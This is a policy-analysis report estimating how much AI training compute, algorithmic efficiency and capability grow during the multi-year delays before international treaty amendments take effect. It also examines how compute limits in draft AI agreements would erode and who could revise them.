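Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and record the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next word. They do this throughout a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A lower loss means better predictions. A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 37 per cent, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47 per cent.

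OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Two days later, METR published an analysis of the data, which covered 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The acceleration is striking because loss normally becomes harder to reduce as it falls.

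The contrast is so large partly because OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved for years. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, about as much as the fitted line falls from late 2022 to early 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with little improvement in loss.

The sudden change may be a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and within months applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power. If so, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. Some of the change could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and that its test sample is small, though he doubts that this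 explains the shape of the curve.

Loss also doesn't measure progress from post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

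*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that among downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as they did among the best downloadable models overall. This may not hold for the leading companies' private models, but if it does, capability would keep growing about half as fast even if pretraining progress stopped completely.

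### Growth rates for later calculations

The table below gives low, central and high yearly rates. It omits pretraining loss because nobody knows how much capability a given fall in loss adds.

The central growth rate for training compute works best for delays of up to about five years. The low rate is safer for longer delays, because training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely. The rates for effective compute may be too high if part of the gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on scale.

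| Measure | Low | Central | High | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.5 times | 5 times | 6 times | Low: current growth in new chip capacity. Central: the trend since 2020. High: growth in new chip capacity in 2023, in case supply surges again. |
| Algorithmic efficiency at the frontier | 1.3 times | 3 times | 4 times | Low: core learning methods only. Central: the 2024 estimate for pretraining. High: Amodei's 2025 guess. |
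| Effective compute | 3.3 times | 15 times | 24 times | The two rows above, multiplied. |
| Algorithmic efficiency in catching up | 3 times | 16 times | 60 times | Low: no faster than the frontier. Central: Scher's median, which outliers affect less than his mean. High: his weighted mean. |
| Length of tasks completed | 3 times | 5.5 times | 10 times | Low: the rate before 2024. Central: midway between low and high in ratio terms, in case the recent pace is temporary. High: the rate in early 2026. |
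| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points | 14 points | 20 points | Low: models without reasoning. Central: reasoning models. High: the pace of new records between November 2025 and April 2026. |

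## How much would AI change during delays of these lengths?

At current growth rates, the training compute of the largest AI models would grow about 35-fold over a delay as long as the Kigali Amendment's (2.2 years), and effective compute would grow about 400-fold. Delays of more than about five years are too long to forecast this way. During several past delays that overlap with the recorded history of AI, the largest training runs grew between about tenfold and about 80-million-fold. How much this matters for an amendment depends on what it regulates, because AI's effects on society may change more slowly than the models.

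### Delays of two or three years

Growth over a delay of t years is g^t, where g is the yearly growth factor. For the Kigali Amendment's 2.2 years, the central growth rates from the previous section give:

training compute: 5^2.2 ≈ 35

algorithmic efficiency: 3^2.2 ≈ 11

effective compute: (5 × 3)^2.2 ≈ 390

For example, if the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP when governments adopted an amendment, the largest run would use about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP when the amendment entered into force. Each operation would also achieve as much as 11 did at adoption.

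Small differences in the delay have large effects because, at 15-fold growth a year, each extra month adds about 25 per cent to effective compute. Without its fixed start date, the Kigali Amendment would have entered into force after 1.3 years, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold in that time. Waiting for the fixed date multiplies that growth by 11.

The next table repeats the calculation for Amended Protocol II, the rules on mines and booby-traps, which took 2.6 years to enter into force. It uses the low, central and high growth rates. The last row multiplies the yearly gain in index points by 2.6.

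| Measure | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11 times | 66 times | 105 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency at the frontier | 2 times | 17 times | 37 times |
| Effective compute | 21 times | 1,100 times | 3,900 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency in catching up | 17 times | 1,400 times | 42,000 times |
| Length of tasks completed | 17 times | 84 times | 400 times |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 points | 36 points | 52 points |

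The result for effective compute depends most on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. If training compute grows at its central rate, moving efficiency from its low rate to its high rate raises the result from 130 times to 2,400 times, a 19-fold difference. If efficiency improves at its central rate, moving training compute from its low rate to its high rate raises it from 190 times to 1,800 times, a tenfold difference.

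The range for training compute is wider than measurement error alone would justify because its low rate, 2.5 times a year, allows for a slowdown that has not yet happened. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for growth is four to six times a year, or 37 to 105 times over 2.6 years.

Efficiency may also be the input whose rate of improvement is most likely to change. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the current acceleration in AI research. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If that happens, even the high rate could be too low. But if gw is right that OpenAI's recent jump came from applying two years of accumulated research at once, efficiency gains may soon slow again.

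The widest range in the table is for catching up with an existing model. After 2.6 years at the central rate, a developer would need less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is close to the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, which Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* puts at roughly 10^23 FLOP. At the low rate, the developer would still need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Current evidence is not enough to tell whether a delay of this length could make a model that only the richest companies can train affordable to many others or only to a few more.

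### How far ahead the growth rates hold

If training compute grew fivefold a year for the 24.2 years that the Basel ban on waste exports took to enter into force, it would increase by a factor of about 8 × 10^16. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run larger by that factor would use about 4 × 10^43 FLOP. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, and would take almost 900 trillion years to finish the run.

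Developers would run out of money long before that. If training costs keep growing at the current rate, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in five and a half years. The whole industry's capital spending on AI is only now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the total supply of AI chips only while others own most AI compute. Epoch AI expects that Anthropic and OpenAI may hold a much larger share within a few years.

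Growth from longer training runs may end sooner. Since 2020, developers have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, partly because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029.

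Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If developers could not replace that third, growth would fall from five times a year to about three times a year, and training compute would grow 16-fold over 2.6 years instead of 66-fold. Developers could make up for it by using more chips at once, but they would then reach the limits on money and chip supply sooner.

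Extrapolation is defensible for delays of up to about five years. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, a little over four years away. If training compute grew fivefold a year for four years from Grok 4's level, a training run would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Completing it in nine months, with chips working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would take the equivalent of 33 million H100s, or 22 times the capacity of the largest known data centre.

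The industry might be able to supply that many chips. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. After ten years of fivefold annual growth, the same calculation gives about 500 billion H100s, or roughly 60 for every person alive.

The uncertainty also compounds, because the high growth rate for training compute is 2.4 times the low one. The high forecast is ten times the low one after 2.6 years, which a government could perhaps plan around, and 80 times after five years. After the 8.1 years that the Doha Amendment took, it is 1,200 times the low one, a range that a government could hardly plan around.

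A five-year limit happens to fall between the fast amendments and the slow ones, so the formula works only for the fast ones.

Even a fast amendment can take years to bind the countries that matter most. The Kigali Amendment took 4.9 years to bind China, and training compute would grow about 2,700-fold over a delay of that length. India and the United States were bound later still, after delays too long for the growth formula to be reliable.

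### What happened to AI during past delays

Measuring how much AI changed during past delays doesn't require a forecast. Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 AI models from the 1950s onwards, so the largest known training run when states adopted an amendment can be compared with the largest when it entered into force.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the database counts the compute for both pretraining and later fine-tuning. The figures are approximate. Epoch AI gives an error margin of a factor of three in either direction for its confident estimates, and a factor of 31 for its most speculative ones. If two independent estimates could each be wrong by a factor of three, the growth calculated from them could be wrong by a factor of about five.

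Few individual records exist for earlier dates, so the table uses trend lines from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). The last column shows what steady fivefold growth would have produced over the same period.

| Amendment | Period | Largest known run at the start (FLOP) | Largest known run at the end (FLOP) | Actual growth | Growth at 5 times a year |
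|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | July 2005 to May 2016 | About 5 × 10^13 | About 4 × 10^21 | About 80 million times | 35 million times |
| Doha (climate) | December 2012 to December 2020 | 10^17 to 10^18 | Over 10^23 | About 450,000 times | 460,000 times |
| Kigali (refrigerant gases) | October 2016 to January 2019 | About 10^22 | Over 10^23 | At least 10 times | 35 times |
| Data-protection protocol | May 2018 to December 2026, still pending | Over 10^23 | 5 × 10^26 | At most 5,000 times | 1 million times |

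The nuclear material amendment was adopted in 2005 and entered into force in May 2016, and a forecast of AI training compute over that period could have been far too low. Until about 2010, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every 20 months. Growth then sped up as researchers turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and in late 2015 large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend implied. Someone who extended the old trend in 2005 would have predicted less than 100-fold growth by May 2016, which was too low by a factor of nearly a million.

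AI's capabilities changed just as much. In 2005, the best programs for the board game Go still lost to strong amateurs. In March 2016, two months before the amendment entered into force, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

For the Doha Amendment, steady fivefold annual growth closely matches the record. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to an earlier analysis described in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Together, these figures imply about 450,000-fold growth from 2012 to 2020.

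Despite the close match, growth was very uneven, and nearly all of it came in the first five years. In late 2012, a neural network called AlexNet had just won a photo-labeling contest by a wide margin. By the end of 2020, GPT-3 could write passable essays and simple computer programs, and DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments.

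During the Kigali Amendment's delay, the largest known training run grew in a single step, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. According to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), they were the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. The next model with similar training compute, Google's chatbot Meena, appeared in 2020. If governments had adopted an amendment at the end of 2017 and it had taken just as long to enter into force, the largest known training run would hardly have grown during the delay.

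A regulator who tracked only the largest training runs in 2018 would also have missed the most important development of those years, because the largest runs were for programs that played board games. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without studying human games, but it had no direct commercial successors of its size. The language models that led to ChatGPT began with OpenAI's first GPT in June 2018, which used far less compute than AlphaGo Zero.

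The data-protection protocol dates from a few weeks before that first GPT. Its case fits steady fivefold annual growth worst, with actual growth at least 200 times smaller than the formula gives. Most of the gap comes from two periods in which the record for training compute barely rose. From May 2018 to mid-2020, no known model used much more compute than AlphaGo Zero. The second period began in July 2025 with the release of Grok 4, which is still the largest known run, though developers have probably trained larger models without publishing the figures. Excluding both periods leaves about 5.1 years, over which fivefold annual growth gives a factor of about 3,700, consistent with the record.

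Large models also became much more common while the protocol was not yet in force. When states adopted the protocol, only the two AlphaGo models had been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had found 81 such models, from 18 countries, and another 86 that may have passed that level. Some of the newest models do original research. In August 2026, 6 per cent of mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Epoch AI.

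The four cases suggest that fivefold growth is a fair average over long periods since 2012 but a poor guide to any given two-year period. They also give drafters no reason to assume that the current trend will hold until a slow amendment takes effect. The trend changed during the longest of these delays, and no one drafting a treaty in 2005 had good reason to expect that.

### From inputs to capability

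One objection to measuring AI progress by training compute is that treaties are concerned with what AI systems can do and how people use them, and neither changes in step with compute.

Capability grows much more slowly than the compute figures suggest. At the central rates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year while the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points, so each tenfold increase comes with a rise of about 12 points. The 390-fold growth over the Kigali delay therefore corresponds to about 31 points.

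OpenAI's leading model gained 39 points in the 2.3 years from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, based on scores from Lorica and Epoch AI. That is somewhat more than the central rate predicts.

Task length, a more concrete measure of the change, grows about 43-fold over the Kigali delay at the central rate of 5.5-fold growth a year. A model that could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour would be replaced by one that could complete half of those that take a full working week. That is a large change to happen before an amendment takes effect, though smaller than "400 times as much effective compute" suggests.

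Capability can also rise without much progress in pretraining, as it did at OpenAI before 2026, so the formula is better for estimating how much developers put into AI than for forecasting any particular ability.

### How quickly capability affects the world

A harder objection is that rapid progress in capability may not bring equally rapid change in society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it transforms society will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in capability.

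They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Faster discovery would not bring medicines to patients much sooner unless governments and companies also found better ways to test new drugs.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. It argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If so, an amendment on how hospitals or courts use AI could take several years to enter into force and still do so before most of the change it was meant to govern.

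Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos polled American adults that month and again in September, and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. That fits the view that new capabilities take time to cause harm, but three months is short, and a poll of individuals could easily miss attacks on companies or governments.

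Mathematicians adopted AI much faster than the objection suggests. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using it rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Mathematicians need no licence or clinical trial to use a new tool, and they can often check its output themselves. Adoption speed seems to depend heavily on the field, so a single estimate for all of society would be misleading.

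The strongest reason to care about capability itself is that some risks can arise inside the company that develops a model, before anyone else uses it. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Kaplan writes that developers must not let this happen without human oversight, because researchers are still unsure how to align AI with human intentions. Slow adoption by hospitals, courts and most other organisations would not reduce that risk.

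AI already seems to be spreading quickly inside these companies. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. But higher use doesn't necessarily mean faster research, because the agents may do work that wasn't worth a researcher's time before, or produce code that people then have to check.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to measure how much AI speeds up research at a developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so full publication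 might not have settled the question.

Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously too, but they doubt that current tests measure progress towards it. Most tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first experiments, AI agents wrote research papers on their own, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the experiments with newer models.

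Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI can automate open-ended research. If it can't, human researchers will continue to limit progress at the developers, and the growth rates above are more likely to hold or fall. If it can, those rates may rise during a delay of only two years, and the developers would face few of the institutional obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere.

Misuse can also spread faster than ordinary adoption, because a criminal group doesn't need to retrain a profession or wait for a regulator. In October 2026, the best downloadable model for cyber tasks was about as capable as the best private models had been six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI. The Kigali Amendment took about four times that long to enter into force. With a delay that long, a hacking ability that only one company's model had when governments adopted an amendment could be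 freely available for more than a year before it entered into force.

The objection is therefore much stronger for some amendments than for others. Rules on how doctors, judges or employers use AI could probably still work after a delay of several years, because hospitals, courts and workplaces also change slowly. But rules on how companies train, secure or release their most capable models would have to keep up with changes in those models.

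## What would such a delay do to a compute limit in an AI agreement?

If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a fixed limit on training compute becomes about 11 times looser during a delay as long as the Kigali Amendment's. If efficiency grows faster, as some estimates suggest, the limit loosens much more. How much this matters depends on who can change the limit without an amendment, and on whether the agreement slows research that improves efficiency.

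### How a fixed limit ages

Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a each year. After t years, a training run at a limit of T achieves what would have taken more compute at the start:

equivalent compute = T × a^t

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Aaron Scher made his estimates of catch-up, has published a detailed proposal for such a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The aim is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

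They set the limit slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. One of those models, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, a buffer of that size lasts one year. After 2.2 years, the formula gives

10^24 × 3^2.2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

A legal training run would then produce a model as capable as one that took about 10^25 FLOP to train at the start. That is more than twice the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model that the limit would have banned in 2025.

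The next table repeats the calculation for the range of efficiency estimates.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for the limit to lose a factor of ten | What a run at 10^24 FLOP is worth after 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 8.8 years | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 times | 1 year | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 16 times | 10 months | 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 60 times | 7 months | 8 × 10^27 FLOP |

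Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, but a higher one may fit their limit better. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used 500 times the compute the limit allows. A developer working at the limit would therefore be catching up with models that already exist, and could train on their outputs. At the median catch-up rate of 16 times a year, a run within the limit would match Grok 4 after about two and a quarter years. Once the developer had caught up with the best existing models, it would have none left to copy, and its progress would slow to the frontier rate. The limit would probably lose its effect quickly at first and more slowly later. For the same reason, the bottom row of the table is best read as a sign that the limit would have stopped working long before 2.2 years had passed.

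Efficiency can also jump suddenly, which these averages don't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. If efficiency rose smoothly, governments could see the limit weakening and start an amendment early. But a new method with a similar effect could use up the whole buffer within months of its discovery, perhaps with little warning.

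### What else changes during the wait

Like the training limit, the draft's limit on unmonitored chips would become outdated. The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size takes about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so it would need almost two years to reach 10^24, which is too slow to be a practical way to cheat. After 2.2 years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about nine weeks.

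To keep the original level of protection, governments would have to cut the exemption to a third of its size every year. Within about two and a half years, it would cover less than one H100. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

A delay before the treaty first enters into force would also increase the number of models that can stay in use. The draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP each but lets people keep and use them. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were free to download. The same rule would cover every model that developers finished while governments were ratifying the treaty, probably including some far larger than any that exist today.

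If one of those models could cause a catastrophe just by being run, a limit on training would come too late. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how developers train them, and that this would be more invasive. So besides weakening the limit, a long delay could leave governments with a treaty that covers only training when they also need to control use.

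### Ordinary models above the line

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in a special category for systemic risk (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Grok 4 used 50 times that amount. A developer whose largest model takes 10^24 FLOP, and who scales up fivefold a year, will pass the EU threshold in about 17 months while still far behind the frontier.

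Model counts at lower compute levels show how quickly an exceptional amount becomes common. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP by mid-2018, but at least 50 had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

This error doesn't cancel out the first one, because correcting them means moving the threshold in opposite directions. Governments should lower the threshold about threefold a year if they want to hold the permitted level of capability steady, but raise it about fivefold a year if they want to cover only the few largest models. After 2.2 years, a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP should be about 9 × 10^23 for the first purpose and 3.4 × 10^26 for the second, which is almost 400 times higher. Governments that never agreed on the purpose could spend amendment negotiations arguing over whether to raise or lower the threshold.

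A threshold that catches too many models is a smaller problem if it triggers oversight than if it triggers a ban. Under the European law, a developer whose model is above the threshold has extra duties but can still release it, whereas a ban would prevent the model from being built. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore lets officials exempt uses they consider safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

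### Who could change the number

Treaty proposals generally accept that the compute threshold will have to change, but they disagree about how often. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, one proposal would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, while two other researchers want it revised as often as every couple of months. If efficiency tripled each year, it would rise by about 20 per cent in two months.

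The proposals also differ in their lowest thresholds, which range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. That is a 10,000-fold difference, and at threefold growth per year, a limit would take more than eight years to become that far out of date. Some of the spread exists because not all these thresholds trigger the same rules. Still, choosing the wrong initial threshold could easily cause a larger error than taking two years to amend it.

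Scher and colleagues try to avoid slow ratification by giving almost all power to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree on it. Other parties receive the text and an explanation but do not ratify it. A government that objects can withdraw with 12 months' notice, though it must first give up its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. Other states would have to consent in advance to changes that two governments make later, and some may refuse to join on those terms.

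Changing the compute limit doesn't require an amendment. A technical body can propose a new number, which any Council member can veto. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general can change the limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The whole Council must also hold a review conference three years after the treaty enters into force and every three years after that. If efficiency triples each year, it would grow 27-fold between conferences. According to the draft's commentary, the interval may need to be shorter.

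Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. Consensus does make the number hard to raise, but a fixed number becomes looser as efficiency improves, so a government that wants weaker rules only has to veto each reduction. If the director-general cut the limit to 10^23 FLOP after a breakthrough and one of the two governments objected, the old limit would return a month later.

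A related draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a worldwide halt. Under Article XIV of the draft, a third of the parties must support an amendment before the others formally consider it, and every party must then accept it. Amendments recommended by the treaty's Executive Council follow a quicker route, passing unless a party rejects them within 90 days.

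Ninety days would be far faster than any amendment in the earlier tables. Efficiency would grow by about 30 per cent in that time at the threefold rate, or roughly double at the 16-fold rate. But one objection from any party, including a country with no AI industry, would stop the change. The book's draft requires only a majority of the Council to change definitions and methods, presumably including the compute limit. The book's treaty is harder to amend than the one by Scher and colleagues, but its technical details are easier to adjust because no single Council member can veto changes to them.

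In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty in which national AI safety institutes set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Training above the threshold is legal, but the institutes audit the model and can have its development paused if they find the risk unacceptable. Revising the threshold could be quick, since it requires no conference vote or parliamentary ratification. But the arrangement depends on institutes in rival countries trusting one another's judgement, and China had no official national institute when the proposal came out.

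*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is mainly about how governments would lift a limit once AI became safer. It recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit, which would then go up in steps. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

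An expiry date forces governments to return to the subject, which a permanent treaty does not. But by then the limit would in effect have loosened a great deal. After five years at the threefold rate, a training run at the limit would achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start, and after seven years about 2,200 times as much, even if no one had formally raised the limit. Finke recognises that a compute limit would not pause AI development by itself, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

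| Proposal | Who can change the compute limit | How the main text changes | Fixed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, unless a Council member vetoes it. Director-general alone for 30 days in an emergency | Consensus of the Executive Council | Review every three years |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Technical secretariat, with a Council majority | Acceptance by every party, or no rejection within 90 days of a Council recommendation | Review every three years |
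| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes | No procedure proposed | None proposed |
| Finke | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes | No procedure proposed | Ends after five years, with a possible two-year extension |

None of the four designs requires ordinary ratification to change the compute limit. If governments adopted one of them, the long delays in the earlier tables would affect the treaty's entry into force much more than later changes to the limit. The delays would still matter for changes beyond the technical body's powers, and for any treaty whose negotiators refused to delegate the limit.

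### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first legally binding international treaty on AI has not yet entered into force. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The convention needs only five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force three to four months later, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

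In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, which the European Union deposited on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five needed for entry into force but not towards the three that must come from member states. Fifteen of the other signatories are member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The United States, Canada and Japan have also signed.

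Some web pages wrongly report that the convention is already in force or was about to be. An August 2025 update to an article by Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, said that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. More than a year later, the Dutch Treaty Database showed no ratification by any of the three, and France had not signed in its own name.

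If four more ratifications had arrived by the end of October 2026, three of them from member states, the convention could have entered into force on 1 February 2027 at the earliest. That would be 2.7 years after adoption, longer than any of the seven amendments that needed 20 ratifications took, so requiring few ratifications doesn't guarantee speed. The comparison is inexact because a new treaty may require more domestic preparation than an amendment to one a country already applies. The EU's 27 members, more than half of the Council's member states, are also relying on the EU's ratification instead of signing separately, so the three member-state ratifications the convention needs will probably have to come from the other members.

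The convention would be harder to amend than to bring into force. Five ratifications would bring it into force, but any single party could then block an amendment. Article 23 lets the parties discuss amendments at their conference, according to the text published by the Council of Europe. Under Article 28, an amendment also needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers, in which all 46 member governments sit, and it enters into force only after every party has accepted it. The data-protection protocol began with the same requirement, but its drafters included a way around it that became available after five years.

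The convention contains no compute limit, so better algorithms do not weaken it in the same way. It requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, manage its risks and give people a remedy when it violates their rights. These duties are general enough to apply to new models without an amendment, but they leave governments a lot of room to decide what compliance means. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. Even once in force, it would do little to govern how companies train their most capable models.

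### Would a treaty change the growth rates?

The calculations above use growth rates from a world without an AI treaty, but an amendment changes a treaty that already exists. If that treaty limits compute and research, and developers obey it, AI should advance more slowly before the amendment enters into force, and the calculations could badly overstate the damage from the delay.

This objection is convincing for an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. It restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts the design of better AI chips and methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites. Monitored training runs could use only techniques from an approved list. Enforcement is at least conceivable because, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute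 to this research.

Efficiency gains might slow even without perfect enforcement, because those that depend on scale would stop. Catch-up would also slow, because nobody would be training stronger models to copy.

Suppose these measures cut the yearly gain in efficiency from 3 times to 1.2 times, a figure invented for illustration. If an amendment took 2.2 years to enter into force, the compute allowed under the limit would become 1.5 times as effective in that period, instead of 11 times. Even with the Doha Amendment's delay of 8.1 years, it would become only about four times as effective. Governments could tolerate a slow amendment procedure under those conditions.

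The objection fails before the treaty first enters into force, because none of its restrictions bind anyone yet. Developers might speed up, since a model they finish before the ban would remain legal afterwards. Governments could observe the limit voluntarily, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for more than 14 years with their 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. But those governments only had to restrain their own weapons programmes. Private companies carry out most of the largest AI training runs, so a government would usually need a domestic law or the companies' agreement to apply the limit.

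The order of the delays therefore matters. Suppose a treaty takes 2.2 years to enter into force, and governments later need another 2.2 years to amend it. If efficiency triples each year during the first delay and grows 1.2-fold each year during the second, the limit weakens by a factor of about 17, with nearly all of that loss before the treaty takes effect. Without restrictions on research, efficiency could keep tripling each year during both delays, and the limit would weaken by a factor of about 126.

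Most compute limits do not restrict work on algorithms. The European threshold does not, and the conditional treaty would not either. A compute limit alone could speed up or slow down efficiency gains. Developers who cannot use more compute have a stronger reason to use it efficiently, but they also lose the large experiments that show which methods work. There is no good evidence on which effect would be larger, so it is reasonable to assume that efficiency would keep improving at the current rate under a treaty that limits only compute.

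Growth would also slow less in countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The fastest amendments take about that long, so an outsider could catch up before the members finished amending the agreement in response.

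Finke assumes that some countries with a modest ability to develop frontier AI will stay outside the agreement. He recommends a short notice period for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Export controls on chips would slow down the countries that stay outside, but they would still have the chips already there and the research already published.

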